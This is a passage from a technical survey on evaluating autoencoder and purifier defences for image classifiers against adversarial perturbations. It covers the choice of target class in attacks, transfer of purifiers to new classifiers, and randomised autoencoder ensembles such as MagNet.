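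Building the attacker's budget into the encoder may make it possible to train without attacks. *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2020) describes an encoder that compares each patch of an image with a large dictionary of patterns learned from clean images. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$ can change the match between a patch and a pattern $d$ by at most $\epsilon\lVert d\rVert_1$. The encoder discards any match that doesn't exceed this limit by a set margin and keeps only the sign of the rest, so an attacker within the budget can't reverse a sign but can still make a match appear or disappear. The encoder also drops many of the matches at random.

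On CIFAR-10, this defence did significantly better against PGD than Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, even after its designers compensated for the distorted gradients. A transfer attack they devised then reduced the defence's accuracy to slightly below that of adversarial training. Training on clean images can therefore come close to adversarial training if the defence is designed for the right norm and perturbation budget. However, the main version trains the decoder and classifier together, so it does not protect a classifier that has already been trained either.

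Lost clean accuracy is the more serious cost for AdvAE. Bunzel found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers are on average 7.59 points less accurate on clean images than undefended ones with the same or a similar architecture. AdvAE lost 25.7 points. Suppose an operator simply wants to minimise the number of mistakes, and a share $p$ of all inputs are white-box PGD attacks. AdvAE is better than no defence when

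$$63.5(1-p)+43.6p > 89.2(1-p)+10.4p,$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 44%. For Li and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier the threshold is about 32%. For the best model in Bunzel's analysis it is about 7%, even in comparison with a 99.5% accurate undefended classifier that fails on every attacked image. An operator for whom a mistake under attack is far more harmful than an ordinary one would accept a defence at much lower rates of attack.

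## One target class or many

Most of the attacks described so far were untargeted. An experimenter who tests a defence with a targeted attack has to choose a target class, and that choice alone can change the attack's success rate from 100% to 0%.

### The choices and their losses

Let $y$ be the correct class and $z_i$ the defended system's raw score for class $i$ on the altered image. The table gives the quantity the attacker maximises under each choice.

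| Choice | Target class $t$ | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | None | $\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$ |
| One fixed class | The same for every image | $z_t-\max_{i\neq t} z_i$ |
| Random class | Drawn from the wrong classes for each image | $z_t-\max_{i\neq t} z_i$ |
| Least likely class | The class with the lowest score on the clean image | $z_t-\max_{i\neq t} z_i$ |
| Every wrong class in turn | Each $t\neq y$, in separate runs | $z_t-z_y$ |

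Cross-entropy can replace these score differences, as in the two forms of FGSM.

An attack on a fixed, random or least likely class $t$ succeeds only if $t$ outscores every other class. An attacker who tries every class in turn only needs $z_t$ to exceed $z_y$, because the label is then wrong even if a third class outscores both. This attack therefore has an untargeted goal and uses the target classes only as different search directions.

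### Two reachable classes out of nine

Suppose a system with ten classes labels 100 clean images correctly. An attacker can push each image into exactly two of the nine wrong classes within the perturbation budget, and the attack always finds a perturbation if one exists. If the attacker picks one wrong class at random for each image, the attack succeeds on about 2/9 of the images, or 22%. If the attacker tries all nine, it succeeds on every image, so the system's robust accuracy is zero. An experimenter who used random targets and counted the failed attacks as safe images would report about 78%.

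Trying several classes narrows the gap slowly. With three different random targets per image, the chance of including a reachable one is 58%, and it takes eight targets to guarantee one. The problem is worse with more classes. If an ImageNet photograph has two reachable classes among 999 wrong ones, an attack on a random target succeeds 0.2% of the time.

If the experimenter always targets one class, such as "truck", the result depends on how hard it is to turn images into trucks. The error always makes the defence look stronger, because an attacker who can't push an image into "truck" may still be able to push it into another wrong class.

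A successful targeted attack is strong evidence against a defence. Athalye and Carlini's attack on HGD produced the randomly chosen target label for every image, so an untargeted attack could not have succeeded more often. The 2017 attack on MagNet also used random target classes.

### Easy and hard classes for the same network

Carlini and Wagner measured how much the choice of target class affects attacks on undefended networks. They attacked each image towards every wrong class and recorded results for the easiest class, the hardest class and a random one. They call the easiest class the "best case" and the hardest the "worst case" from the attacker's point of view, so the "best case" is the more worrying one for a defender.

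The table gives the mean distortion that the CW attack needed. It succeeded on every image in all of these tests.

| Dataset and norm | Easiest class | Random class | Hardest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |

On CIFAR-10, the hardest target class needed three times as much L2 distortion as the easiest. The spread was wider on ImageNet, where the mean distortion was 0.32 for an untargeted attack, 0.96 for a random target class and 2.22 for the least likely class.

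A weaker attack can succeed or fail depending on the target class. FGSM reached a random class for 42% of MNIST images, the easiest class for 100% and the hardest for 0%. On ImageNet, its success rate was 100% untargeted, 2% for a random class and 0% for the least likely class. Tests with FGSM could therefore make the same network appear completely vulnerable or completely robust, depending on how the target is chosen.

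A defence can also look better if the experimenter chooses the target class differently from one measurement to the next. Carlini and Wagner tested defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the class probabilities that an earlier copy of it produced. On CIFAR-10, the L2 distortion needed roughly doubled after distillation, from 0.17 to 0.36 for the easiest class and from 0.33 to 0.60 for a random class. Comparing the undefended network's easiest class with the distilled network's random class would give an increase from 0.17 to 0.60, a factor of about 3.5.

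### Why an untargeted attack can miss

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so it might seem that nothing could be gained by trying the classes one by one. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, showed why this is wrong with an example of the following kind. An attacker can change a single value by $\delta$, which must stay between −1 and 1. The correct class is 0, and the two wrong classes trail it by

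$$z_1-z_0=0.9\,\delta-1,\qquad z_2-z_0=-1.2\,\delta-1.$$

The attack succeeds if either difference becomes positive. The difference for class 1 is at most −0.1, at $\delta=1$, but the difference for class 2 reaches 0.2 at $\delta=-1$.

Untargeted PGD moves toward whichever wrong class has the highest score. If it starts at a positive $\delta$, that is class 1, and PGD gets stuck at $\delta=1$, where the label is still correct. If it starts at a negative $\delta$, that is class 2, and the attack succeeds. A single random start succeeds half the time, and at least one of two random starts succeeds 75% of the time. Running two targeted attacks, one for class 1 and one for class 2, always produces a success.

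Gowal and colleagues call the second approach MultiTargeted. They proved that if the scores are linear within the budget and the set of permitted inputs is convex, one run per wrong class always finds the best attack. They also generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Untargeted PGD with two starts always succeeded when an attacker could push the input into either wrong class, but it succeeded on only 92.39% of inputs when just one wrong class was reachable. With more classes, it also did worse as fewer of them were reachable. Good defences leave few classes reachable, so untargeted PGD is most likely to miss adversarial examples when the defence is strong.

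Adversarially trained deep networks, though nonlinear, often behave almost linearly near an image. The next table compares the two attacks at equal numbers of gradient steps. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

| Adversarially trained classifier | Budget | Accuracy, untargeted PGD | Accuracy, MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry's group | 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
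| MNIST, Mądry's group | 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% |

The gains on CIFAR-10 are only about half a point, but the untargeted attack was already very strong, with 180 starts of 1,000 steps each. On MNIST, MultiTargeted did slightly worse. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST network was far from linear around the images, so many random starts were more useful than many target classes.

The choice of attack also changed a ranking on ImageNet. Other researchers had trained two large networks against random target classes, one with extra blocks to denoise its internal features. The denoising network was more robust against both random targets and untargeted PGD, but the two were about equally robust against MultiTargeted at 16/255. Gowal and colleagues suggest that denoising had reduced the number of reachable classes. By the arithmetic above, that would lower the success rate of random-target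 attacks even if just as many images remained vulnerable.

### The targeted part of AutoAttack

AutoAttack uses the same idea. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, gave it a targeted version of self-adjusting PGD that runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. On CIFAR-10 that covers every wrong class, while on ImageNet it skips 990 unpromising ones. Each run maximises

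$$-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12\,(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})},$$

where $\pi_1$, $\pi_3$ and $\pi_4$ are the classes with the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. The numerator is the familiar difference between the correct class and the target. The denominator cancels the scale of the scores: a network that multiplies all its scores by ten makes the same predictions, and this loss stays the same too. Cross-entropy does not have this property. When the scores are large, the probability of the correct class rounds to 1, the gradient becomes zero, and PGD stops making progress.

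Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted attacks that used the same type of loss. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted attack lowered accuracy more than the untargeted one on 35 of 36 networks. For the network from Mądry's group, accuracy was 46.03% under the untargeted attack and 44.28% under the targeted one, a gap of 1.75 points. The largest gap was 12.48 points. On MNIST, the untargeted attack lowered accuracy more on six of nine networks. The comparison slightly favours the targeted attack, because it had nine runs per image and the untargeted one had five.

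Some of AutoAttack's largest drops in accuracy come more from changing the loss than from changing the target classes. One CIFAR-10 defence had 71.40% accuracy under untargeted PGD with cross-entropy. Changing the loss and adding restarts reduced this to 49.40%, and targeting each of the nine other classes separately reduced it to 37.54%. Its designers had reported 68.7%.

In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues later measured what each stage of AutoAttack contributes, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 8/255. For three adversarially trained networks, the untargeted first stage succeeded on 28.6%, 38.8% and 40.3% of the images. Adding the targeted stage raised these figures to 32.2%, 41.4% and 41.8%, and the two remaining stages added at most 0.1 percentage points. For a fourth network, which relies on distorted gradients, the targeted stage raised the success rate from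 64.3% to 75.6%, and the gradient-free Square Attack then raised it to 86.5%.

The fourth network's result is a good reason to keep both the targeted stage and the gradient-free attack when testing a purifier that might distort gradients. Designers may be tempted to omit the targeted stage because of the computation it requires. On the first network, it increased the average number of passes per image from 196 to 1,440, and an autoencoder adds computation to every pass.

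### Networks that produce perturbations

An attacker who needs perturbations for many images can train a network to produce them. Let $G_\psi$ be this attack network, with parameters $\psi$, and let $M$ be the defended system. For one target class $t$, the attacker solves

$$\min_\psi\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[L\big(M(x+G_\psi(x)),t\big)\Big],$$

with a limit on the size of the output. Training is slow, but afterwards each image needs only one pass through $G_\psi$ instead of many gradient steps.

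A network trained for one target class can aim only at that class, so an attacker who wanted to choose any of ImageNet's 1,000 labels would need 1,000 networks. The alternative is to give the network the target class as a second input, $G_\psi(x,t)$, and vary $t$ during training. The attacker can then choose the class at run time, or try every class on an image and keep any that work. Han and colleagues developed such a network in 2019.

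The attack is adaptive only if the attacker trains the network through the autoencoder and classifier together. Otherwise, testing with the network's perturbations is another way of replaying a fixed attack, even if the network can target many classes.

### An autoencoder tested with four choices of target

Sivaslioglu, Catak and Şahinbaş (2021) tested an autoencoder defence against targeted and untargeted attacks on MNIST in *A Generative Model Based Adversarial Security of Deep Learning and Linear Classifier*, published in *Informatica*. Their main autoencoder compresses each image from 784 numbers to 28. They trained the protected classifier on the autoencoder's reconstructions, so the systems with and without the autoencoder also use differently trained classifiers.

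For a linear classifier, they ran an untargeted attack and three targeted ones. The first targeted attack aimed each digit at the label that the untargeted attack had most often produced for it, such as 8 for a 3. The second aimed each digit at one of its rarest mistakes, and the third aimed every digit at 7. Adding up the correct predictions in their published tables gives these accuracies:

| Attack | Without autoencoder | With autoencoder |
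|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 3.8% | 93.0% |
| Most common mistake | 10.5% | 94.4% |
| Every digit aimed at 7 | 17.3% | 96.2% |
| Rarest mistake | 18.5% | 95.7% |

The untargeted attack did the most damage to both systems, as expected if many images have only a few reachable classes. However, part of the difference in the third row arises because 1,021 of the 10,000 test images were already 7s. The attack pushed these images towards their correct label, and the undefended classifier got all of them right. On the other digits its accuracy was only 7.8%. It labelled 70% of them as 7s and gave another 22% some other wrong label. The attack made it label 97% of the 1s as 7s, but only 37% of the 2s.

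They also attacked a neural network with FGSM, with a targeted FGSM that tried to get every image classified as 5, and with the basic iterative method (BIM), which applies FGSM repeatedly.

| Attack | Without autoencoder | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| FGSM | 5.5% | 97.4% |
| FGSM aimed at 5 | 8.9% | 97.6% |
| BIM | 1.4% | 97.5% |

FGSM aimed at 5 was more effective than untargeted FGSM on images of other digits. The undefended network classified only one of these 9,108 images correctly, compared with 4.9% of them under untargeted FGSM. Its overall accuracy was again higher under the targeted attack, at 8.9%, but almost all the images it classified correctly were real 5s. A targeted attack can therefore beat an untargeted one that searches badly, and MultiTargeted exploits this effect.

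Sivaslioglu and colleagues describe attacks on the trained classifier alone, and nothing in the article indicates that the attacks were designed to account for the autoencoder. They call the setting for the linear classifier "black-box" because they only used standard library functions. The results also suggest that the attacker was unaware of the autoencoder. With it in place, BIM lowered the neural network's accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and the system classified two more images correctly under the targeted attack than under no attack. By comparison, PGD lowered AdvAE's accuracy on MNIST by more than four points, even though AdvAE was trained against white-box attacks. The scores of 93% and above are evidence about performance against replayed or similar attacks, whichever label the attacker chose.

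An earlier version of the article, *A Generative Model based Adversarial Security of Deep Learning and Linear Classifier* (Catak, Sivaslioglu and Sahinbas, 2020), recommends autoencoders as a defence for any machine-learning model. It ranks the plain autoencoder first, followed by the sparse and denoising versions, with the variational autoencoder last. The published tables only partly support this order. The variational autoencoder scored low mostly because it reduced each image to two numbers. This compression lowered the neural network's accuracy on clean images to 69.4%, and the attacks lowered it by at most five more points.

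The denoising autoencoder had the lowest accuracy in two of the three attacks on the neural network, at 29.8% under both targeted FGSM and BIM. In both cases the system labelled every image 2, 6 or 7, although 5 was the target class in the targeted attack. A fault in those runs seems more likely than a successful attack.

### When the target is an image

An autoencoder outputs an image, so an attacker can also choose a target image $x_t$ and try to make the autoencoder reconstruct it from a slightly altered $x$. One way is to solve

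$$\min_\delta\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+c\,\lVert AE(x+\delta)-x_t\rVert_2^2.$$

The attacker can also match the internal codes by replacing the second term with $c\,\lVert e(x+\delta)-e(x_t)\rVert_2^2$. For a variational autoencoder, the attacker can compare the two code distributions instead.

An attack on an autoencoder has no label to flip, and any rule for when a reconstruction is close enough to the target image $x_t$ would be arbitrary. An experimenter can avoid such a rule by repeating the attack with many values of $c$ and plotting the distance between the output and $x_t$ against the size of the perturbation. With no perturbation, the output is the reconstruction of $x$. At the other extreme, the attacker replaces $x$ with $x_t$ and gets the best reconstruction of $x_t$ the autoencoder can produce. When both axes run from 0 to 1 between these extremes, the area under the curve measures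 resistance to the attack. A small area means small perturbations bring the output close to the target, while a straight line between the extremes has an area of 0.5.

Sivaslioglu and colleagues summarise experiments of this type by Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues, who attacked three variational autoencoders. No attack produced a convincing copy of the target image while keeping the perturbation invisible. DRAW resisted the attacks best. It builds an image in several steps, attending to part of it at each step.

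This is reassuring for compressing images with an autoencoder, but much less so for using one as a purifier. To defeat a purifier, an attacker only needs an output that the classifier mislabels, whether or not it looks like a particular image. Vacanti and Van Looveren's reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images could look like noise and still receive the correct label, so a reconstruction that looks like noise could also receive a wrong one. A successful image-target attack would still be more dangerous in one respect, because the attacker can compute it without any classifier, and if the autoencoder outputs a convincing truck, almost any classifier behind it will label it a truck.

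## When the classifier behind the autoencoder is replaced

A purifier outputs an image, so any classifier for the same kind of image can receive it. Li and colleagues argue that a trained purifier can therefore protect other classifiers directly. AAA's results with three classifiers do not show whether this is true, because all three were used to train the autoencoder. Testing the claim requires a transfer classifier, which the owner attaches only after training.

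### How to test a replacement

Let $F_A$ be the native classifier, $F_B$ the transfer classifier, and $AE$ the autoencoder, which stays exactly as it was after training with $F_A$. An end-to-end attack on the new system computes

$$\delta=\arg\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(F_B(AE(x+\delta)),y\big).$$

Experimenters sometimes run easier tests on the same system:

| Attack computed on | What the attack leaves out |
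|---|---|
| $F_A(AE(x))$, the old system | The new classifier |
| $F_B(x)$, the new classifier alone | The autoencoder |
| $F_B(AE(x))$, the new system | Nothing |

Replaying adversarial examples from the old system shows only whether they still work after the classifier is replaced. Attacking $F_B$ alone is the oblivious attack from earlier sections, applied to the new classifier. *Purify++* (2023) calls the oblivious attack grey-box, while *CAP-GAN* (2021) classes it as white-box and treats the end-to-end attack as a separate white-box setting.

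When the classifier is replaced, accuracy on clean images matters as much as accuracy under attack, because the new classifier may misclassify the autoencoder's output even when the input image is unaltered.

### AdvAE with four other classifiers

Li and colleagues trained AdvAE with one convolutional MNIST classifier, then put it in front of four others and attacked each new system end to end. Three of the four were also convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters all over the image. The fourth was fully connected, with a separate weight from every pixel to every unit in its first layer. In a second experiment, they trained the autoencoder with the original classifier and two other convolutional ones, A and B.

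| Classifier behind AdvAE | Clean, trained with one | PGD, trained with one | Clean, trained with three | PGD, trained with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.1% (native) | 94.8% (native) | not reported | not reported |
| Convolutional A | 98.1% | 90.7% | 99.0% (native) | 95.7% (native) |
| Convolutional B | 96.8% | 88.2% | 99.1% (native) | 93.8% (native) |
| Convolutional C | 96.5% | 90.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
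| Fully connected D | 79.7% | 71.8% | 95.0% | 85.4% |

When the autoencoder is trained with a single classifier, replacing that classifier lowers accuracy under PGD by four to seven points for the other convolutional networks and by 23 points for the fully connected one. Most of the 23-point fall occurs even without an attack, because the fully connected system misclassifies a fifth of the clean images. Judging by the clean and PGD accuracies, PGD succeeded on about 10% of the images that this system had classified correctly, compared with 4% for the original system.

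Li and colleagues report that training with three classifiers improved transfer in every case. But classifiers A and B were among those three, so only the results on C and D still measure transfer. Accuracy under PGD rose by 2.5 points on C, which is small for a single run on 1,000 images, and by 13.6 points on D. PGD's success rate on D stayed at about 10%, so accuracy under attack rose because the extra training classifiers made the autoencoder's output easier for D to recognise.

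The classifiers ranked in the same order under the CW attack, which AdvAE did not use in training. Accuracy was 82.7% on the native classifier, between 71.7% and 77.9% on the three convolutional replacements, and 50.2% on the fully connected one. Training with three classifiers raised accuracy on the fully connected one to 69.7%.

Li and colleagues did not try any of this on CIFAR-10 and left it for future work. CIFAR-10 needs larger networks, and they called transfer between those networks a challenging research topic.

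### AAA with and without the reconstruction loss

Vaishnavi and colleagues tested how the training loss affects transfer. They trained autoencoders with the classification loss, the reconstruction loss or both, then attached a fully connected classifier that had not been used to train them. They attacked the new system end to end with both PGD and CW, counting a CW attack as successful only if the L2 norm of the perturbation was below 3.

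| Training | Native, PGD | Transfer, clean | Transfer, PGD | Transfer, CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no defence | 0% | 98.00% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, classification loss | 90.44% | 28.75% | 11.85% | 1.94% |
| MNIST, reconstruction loss | 89.20% | 98.21% | 82.17% | 57.16% |
| MNIST, both losses | 91.13% | 98.12% | 85.33% | 76.61% |
| MNIST, adversarial training of each classifier | 88.81% | 93.32% | 71.76% | 26.64% |
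| Fashion-MNIST, no defence | 5.40% | 89.74% | 4.33% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, classification loss | 68.29% | 33.60% | 22.54% | 31.32% |
| Fashion-MNIST, reconstruction loss | 21.87% | 88.38% | 28.71% | 54.83% |
| Fashion-MNIST, both losses | 63.98% | 74.44% | 49.67% | 62.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training of each classifier | 62.16% | 79.11% | 61.28% | 24.50% |

When the autoencoder is trained on classification loss alone, the transfer classifier correctly labels only 28.75% of clean MNIST digits passed through it, compared with 98% when it receives the digits directly. Adding the reconstruction loss restores the classifier's clean accuracy and protects it against PGD better than adversarially training the same classifier does.

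The results on Fashion-MNIST are less encouraging. With both losses, the transfer classifier loses 15 points of clean accuracy and scores 49.67% under PGD. Adversarial training does better on both measures, so it is the better choice for an owner who can retrain the new classifier and is mainly concerned about PGD. The reconstruction loss improves accuracy under PGD because the new system classifies more clean images correctly. With or without this loss, PGD succeeds on about 33% of the Fashion-MNIST images that the system classifies correctly when they are clean.

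Training the autoencoder with reconstruction loss alone, by contrast, lowers clean accuracy on the Fashion-MNIST transfer classifier by only about one point. But PGD then causes that classifier to misclassify most images, as it does with the native classifier.

Vaishnavi and colleagues write that on CIFAR-10 the autoencoder was about as robust as before on its native classifier but gave no such benefit to other classifiers, even with the reconstruction loss. They published no figures for this experiment.

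### Output that only one classifier can read

Vaishnavi and colleagues suggest that the classification loss lets the autoencoder overfit to its native classifier. They argue that classifiers trained on the same data tend to agree about natural images, so output that resembles natural images should work with all of them.

The two-dimensional example can show how this happens. The native classifier's score is $x_1+5x_2$, and clean points have $x_2=0$. Suppose the owner replaces it with a classifier whose score is $x_1-3x_2$. The two agree on every clean point. Now compare the projection $(x_1,0)$ with an autoencoder that moves all the information into the other coordinate:

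| Autoencoder's output | Score from native classifier | Score from replacement |
|---|---|---|
| $(x_1,\ 0)$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $(0,\ x_1/5)$ | $x_1$ | $-0.6\,x_1$ |

The native classifier gives the same score with either autoencoder for every input, clean or attacked, so any classification loss is the same for both. When the classifier is replaced, the second autoencoder reverses every label, even on clean inputs.

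Either remedy from the experiments would rule out the bad autoencoder. Penalising reconstruction error would work because the bad autoencoder turns the clean point (1, 0) into (0, 0.2), a squared error of 1.04, while the projection has no error. Training with both classifiers would work because, if the output is $(p,q)$ and both $p+5q$ and $p-3q$ have to equal $x_1$, the only solution is $p=x_1$ and $q=0$. Real training only requires correct labels, which constrains the autoencoder less. This may be why training with three classifiers helped AdvAE's fully connected replacement but didn't bring it up to the level of the others.

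The MNIST results fit this account well. The native classifier labels 99.08% of the reconstructions correctly, so they still contain enough information to identify the digit. But the transfer classifier mislabels most of them, and people mostly cannot recognise the digits either.

AdvAE's MNIST version also had no reconstruction loss and was trained with one classifier, yet the fully connected replacement still recognised 79.7% of clean digits, and the convolutional ones more than 96%. Leaving out the reconstruction loss can therefore lead to unreadable output, but does not always do so. The attacks cannot explain the gap between 79.7% and 28.75%, because both figures are for clean images. The two teams used different autoencoders and different fully connected classifiers. Li and colleagues' classifier was trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training and might have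 made it more tolerant of unusual inputs. The classification loss may also have many equally good solutions, with separate training runs ending at different ones. If so, repeating the experiment a few times would show a wide spread of results.

The type of classifier also matters. AdvAE lost far more clean accuracy on the fully connected network than on the convolutional ones. Vaishnavi and colleagues used only fully connected networks as replacements in their published tests, which may explain some of the collapse they saw. Testing their classification-only autoencoder in front of another convolutional network would show how much.

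### Transfer on CIFAR-10

More recent purifiers do transfer on CIFAR-10 under an end-to-end attack. In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) start from a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. They found that adversarial perturbations make it much worse at this, so their purifier adjusts the image in small steps, within a set limit, to reduce the reconstruction error before passing it to the classifier. A second version uses MaskDiT, which combines masking with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step.

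They then fine-tuned both versions with a classification loss, using a 28-layer Wide ResNet as the classifier. This followed *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (2024), which describes freezing the classifier and adding an adversarial classification loss to the purifier's original loss. The table gives accuracy at 8/255 when they moved the purifiers to two other networks without retraining. The attack was PGD with 200 steps, averaging the gradient over 20 random runs of the purifier at each step. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, is not tuned to any classifier.

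| Purifier | Wide ResNet, 28 layers | Wide ResNet, 70 layers | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder, fine-tuned | 45.2% (native) | 44.3% | 43.7% |
| MaskDiT, fine-tuned | 62.1% (native) | 58.4% | 54.2% |
| DiffPure | not reported | 42.2% | 38.0% |

The masked autoencoder loses at most 1.5 points when its classifier is replaced. MaskDiT loses almost eight with ResNet-50, but part of that loss is probably due to ResNet-50 itself rather than the transfer. DiffPure and MaskDiT both score 4.2 points lower with ResNet-50 than with the 70-layer network, even though DiffPure has no native classifier. Each test used 512 images, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

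We can only guess why this worked where AAA failed. The most likely reason is that these purifiers can hardly produce anything but natural-looking images, because they begin as models of clean images and are allowed to change the input only slightly at run time. All three classifiers are also residual networks, whose layers add their output to their input, so they are much more similar to each other than a convolutional network is to a fully connected one.

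### Transfer on ImageNet

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*, tested a purifier on larger photographs. The purifier, a U-Net with extra residual layers, is trained to translate attacked images into clean ones. A second network is trained to distinguish the purifier's output from real clean images, and further loss terms compare the output with the clean images, both pixel by pixel and by the features a separate classifier extracts. For ImageNet, the researchers prepared 18,000 training images in advance using six attacks.

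They trained a purifier on attacks against InceptionV3 and tested it with two other classifiers. Each cell gives accuracy without the purifier, then with it. The InceptionV3 row comes from their main tests.

| Classifier | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 (native) | 76.8% → 76.1% | 2.4% → 69.8% | 0.5% → 70.4% |
| InceptionResNetV2 | 80.8% → 78.2% | 8.7% → 70.1% | 0.4% → 74.1% |
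| ResNet50V2 | 66.9% → 63.8% | 1.7% → 47.8% | 0.0% → 40.1% |

As with AdvAE, transfer works best between similar networks. InceptionResNetV2 takes much of its design from the Inception family. Under AutoAttack, the purifier restores its accuracy to 92% of its undefended level on clean images, the same percentage as for InceptionV3. For ResNet50V2, the figure is only 60%.

Zhang and colleagues describe the attacks as white-box, but the attacker knew only the classifier. For each replacement classifier, they computed new adversarial examples against that classifier alone and then purified them. They report no attack on the purifier and classifier together. HGD also did well in this kind of test before end-to-end attacks defeated it.

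Two of their own results call for caution. Accuracy barely changed as they raised the PGD budget from 2/255 to 10/255 and the number of steps from 10 to 100, as one would expect if the attack doesn't take the purifier into account. And on CIFAR-10, the classifier labelled 94.6% of purified FGSM images correctly, but only 89.6% of unaltered images. A purifier that removed the perturbation perfectly would return the unaltered images and score 89.6%, so the extra five points suggest that it takes information from the perturbation itself. FGSM pushes the image away from the correct class, so a purifier that pushes back too far moves it towards that class. An attacker who knew about the purifier would avoid perturbations that help it in this way.

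Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, changed both the dataset and the classifier. Their purifier is a masked autoencoder that learns to restore clean images from attacked ones with no classification loss. They trained it only on CIFAR-10, then placed it in front of a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell from 80.9% to 77.8%, and accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 70.6%, not far below the 73.9% of a version trained on ImageNet. The clean result is good evidence that a purifier trained to restore images produces output that a new classifier can use.

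The 70.6% is much weaker evidence, since Chen and Lu deliberately used attacks that ignore the purifier. DiffPure's scores suggest how much this matters. It scored 67.1% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 in Chen and Lu's comparison, but 30.2% with a ResNet-101 when Dou and colleagues attacked it end to end at the same budget. The change of classifier is unlikely to explain the 37-point gap.

This literature mostly lacks end-to-end tests across several ImageNet classifiers. Dou and colleagues used only ResNet-101 for ImageNet. *MANI-Pure* (2025) reports adaptive attacks on a purifier with two classifiers on CIFAR-10, a vision transformer and a ResNet, but only with the transformer on ImageNet. There is little reason to expect the missing tests to show strong robustness. *FlowPure* (2025) reports that every purifier it compared collapsed under fully adaptive white-box attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities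 in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that perturbations made for one purifier can work on others, so an attacker may not need access to the purifier being attacked.

### Retraining the autoencoder through queries

When transfer fails, the owner could retrain the autoencoder with the new classifier. Vaishnavi and colleagues propose estimating the classifier's gradients if they are not available. The owner would change each value of the autoencoder's output slightly, observe how the classifier's scores change, and pass the estimated gradient back through the autoencoder, whose parameters are known.

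They did not try it. In the plain version, estimating one gradient means changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values up and down, which takes 6,144 queries. A single pass through the 50,000 training images would need about 307 million queries, and AdvAE was trained for 30 to 50 passes. Creating the adversarial examples would take additional queries. SPSA needs far fewer queries per estimate but gives noisier gradients.

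## When the defence is random or is retrained

The owner of a classifier can change the autoencoder in front of it without changing the classifier, either by picking an autoencoder at random for each image or by retraining it when new attacks appear. Both changes can spoil adversarial examples that an attacker computed earlier. An attacker who accounts for the change is a harder test of the defence.

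### Eight autoencoders and a random draw

Meng proposed picking one of several autoencoders at random for each session, or even each image, to stop an attacker who knew the reformer. This is similar to the way a cipher relies on a random key.

This only helps if the autoencoders fail on different images. Meng therefore trained $n$ of them together with the loss

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{MSE}\big(x,AE_i(x)\big)-\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{MSE}\Big(AE_i(x),\tfrac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}AE_j(x)\Big),$$

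where MSE is the mean squared error. The first sum is the usual reconstruction error. The second rewards each autoencoder for differing from the group's average output, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the reward.

For the test on CIFAR-10, Meng trained eight autoencoders of the same design with $\alpha=0.2$. The classifier's clean accuracy was between 88.7% and 89.3% with each autoencoder, compared with 90.6% without one. Meng removed MagNet's detectors because the standard CW attack cannot handle several networks that make separate decisions. Each attack used the full parameters of one autoencoder, with the confidence setting $\kappa$ at zero.

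| Autoencoder in use during the test | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The one the attacker used | 0.0% to 0.1% |
| One of the other seven | 90.5% to 94.1% |
| A random choice from all eight | 80.3% to 81.7% |

The last row follows from the other two. For examples computed on the first autoencoder, accuracy averaged 92.7% across the other seven and was zero on the first itself. A random draw avoids the attacked autoencoder seven times out of eight, and

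$$\tfrac78\times 92.7\%+\tfrac18\times 0\%=81.1\%.$$

The 81% figure therefore measures the chance of a mismatch. The same calculation gives 46% with two equally vulnerable autoencoders and 92% with a hundred, although no individual autoencoder is any harder to attack.

An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly can also keep trying until the system picks the autoencoder that the image was designed to fool. If the system randomly draws one of eight autoencoders each time, the probability of this happening at least once in ten attempts is $1-(7/8)^{10}$, or 74%.

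### An attack on all of them at once

Meng also assumed that an attacker could not feasibly fool every autoencoder with one image. The experiment did not test this, because each attack accounted for only one autoencoder. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the assumption in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They kept to the grey-box setting, in which the attacker does not know the parameters of the defender's autoencoders.

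They trained 32 autoencoders of their own as stand-ins for the 16 that the defender would use. They then looked for a single small perturbation that worked on all 32. If $x'=x+\delta$ is the altered image, $R_j$ a reformer and $D_j$ a detector's score with threshold $\tau_j$, the attack solves

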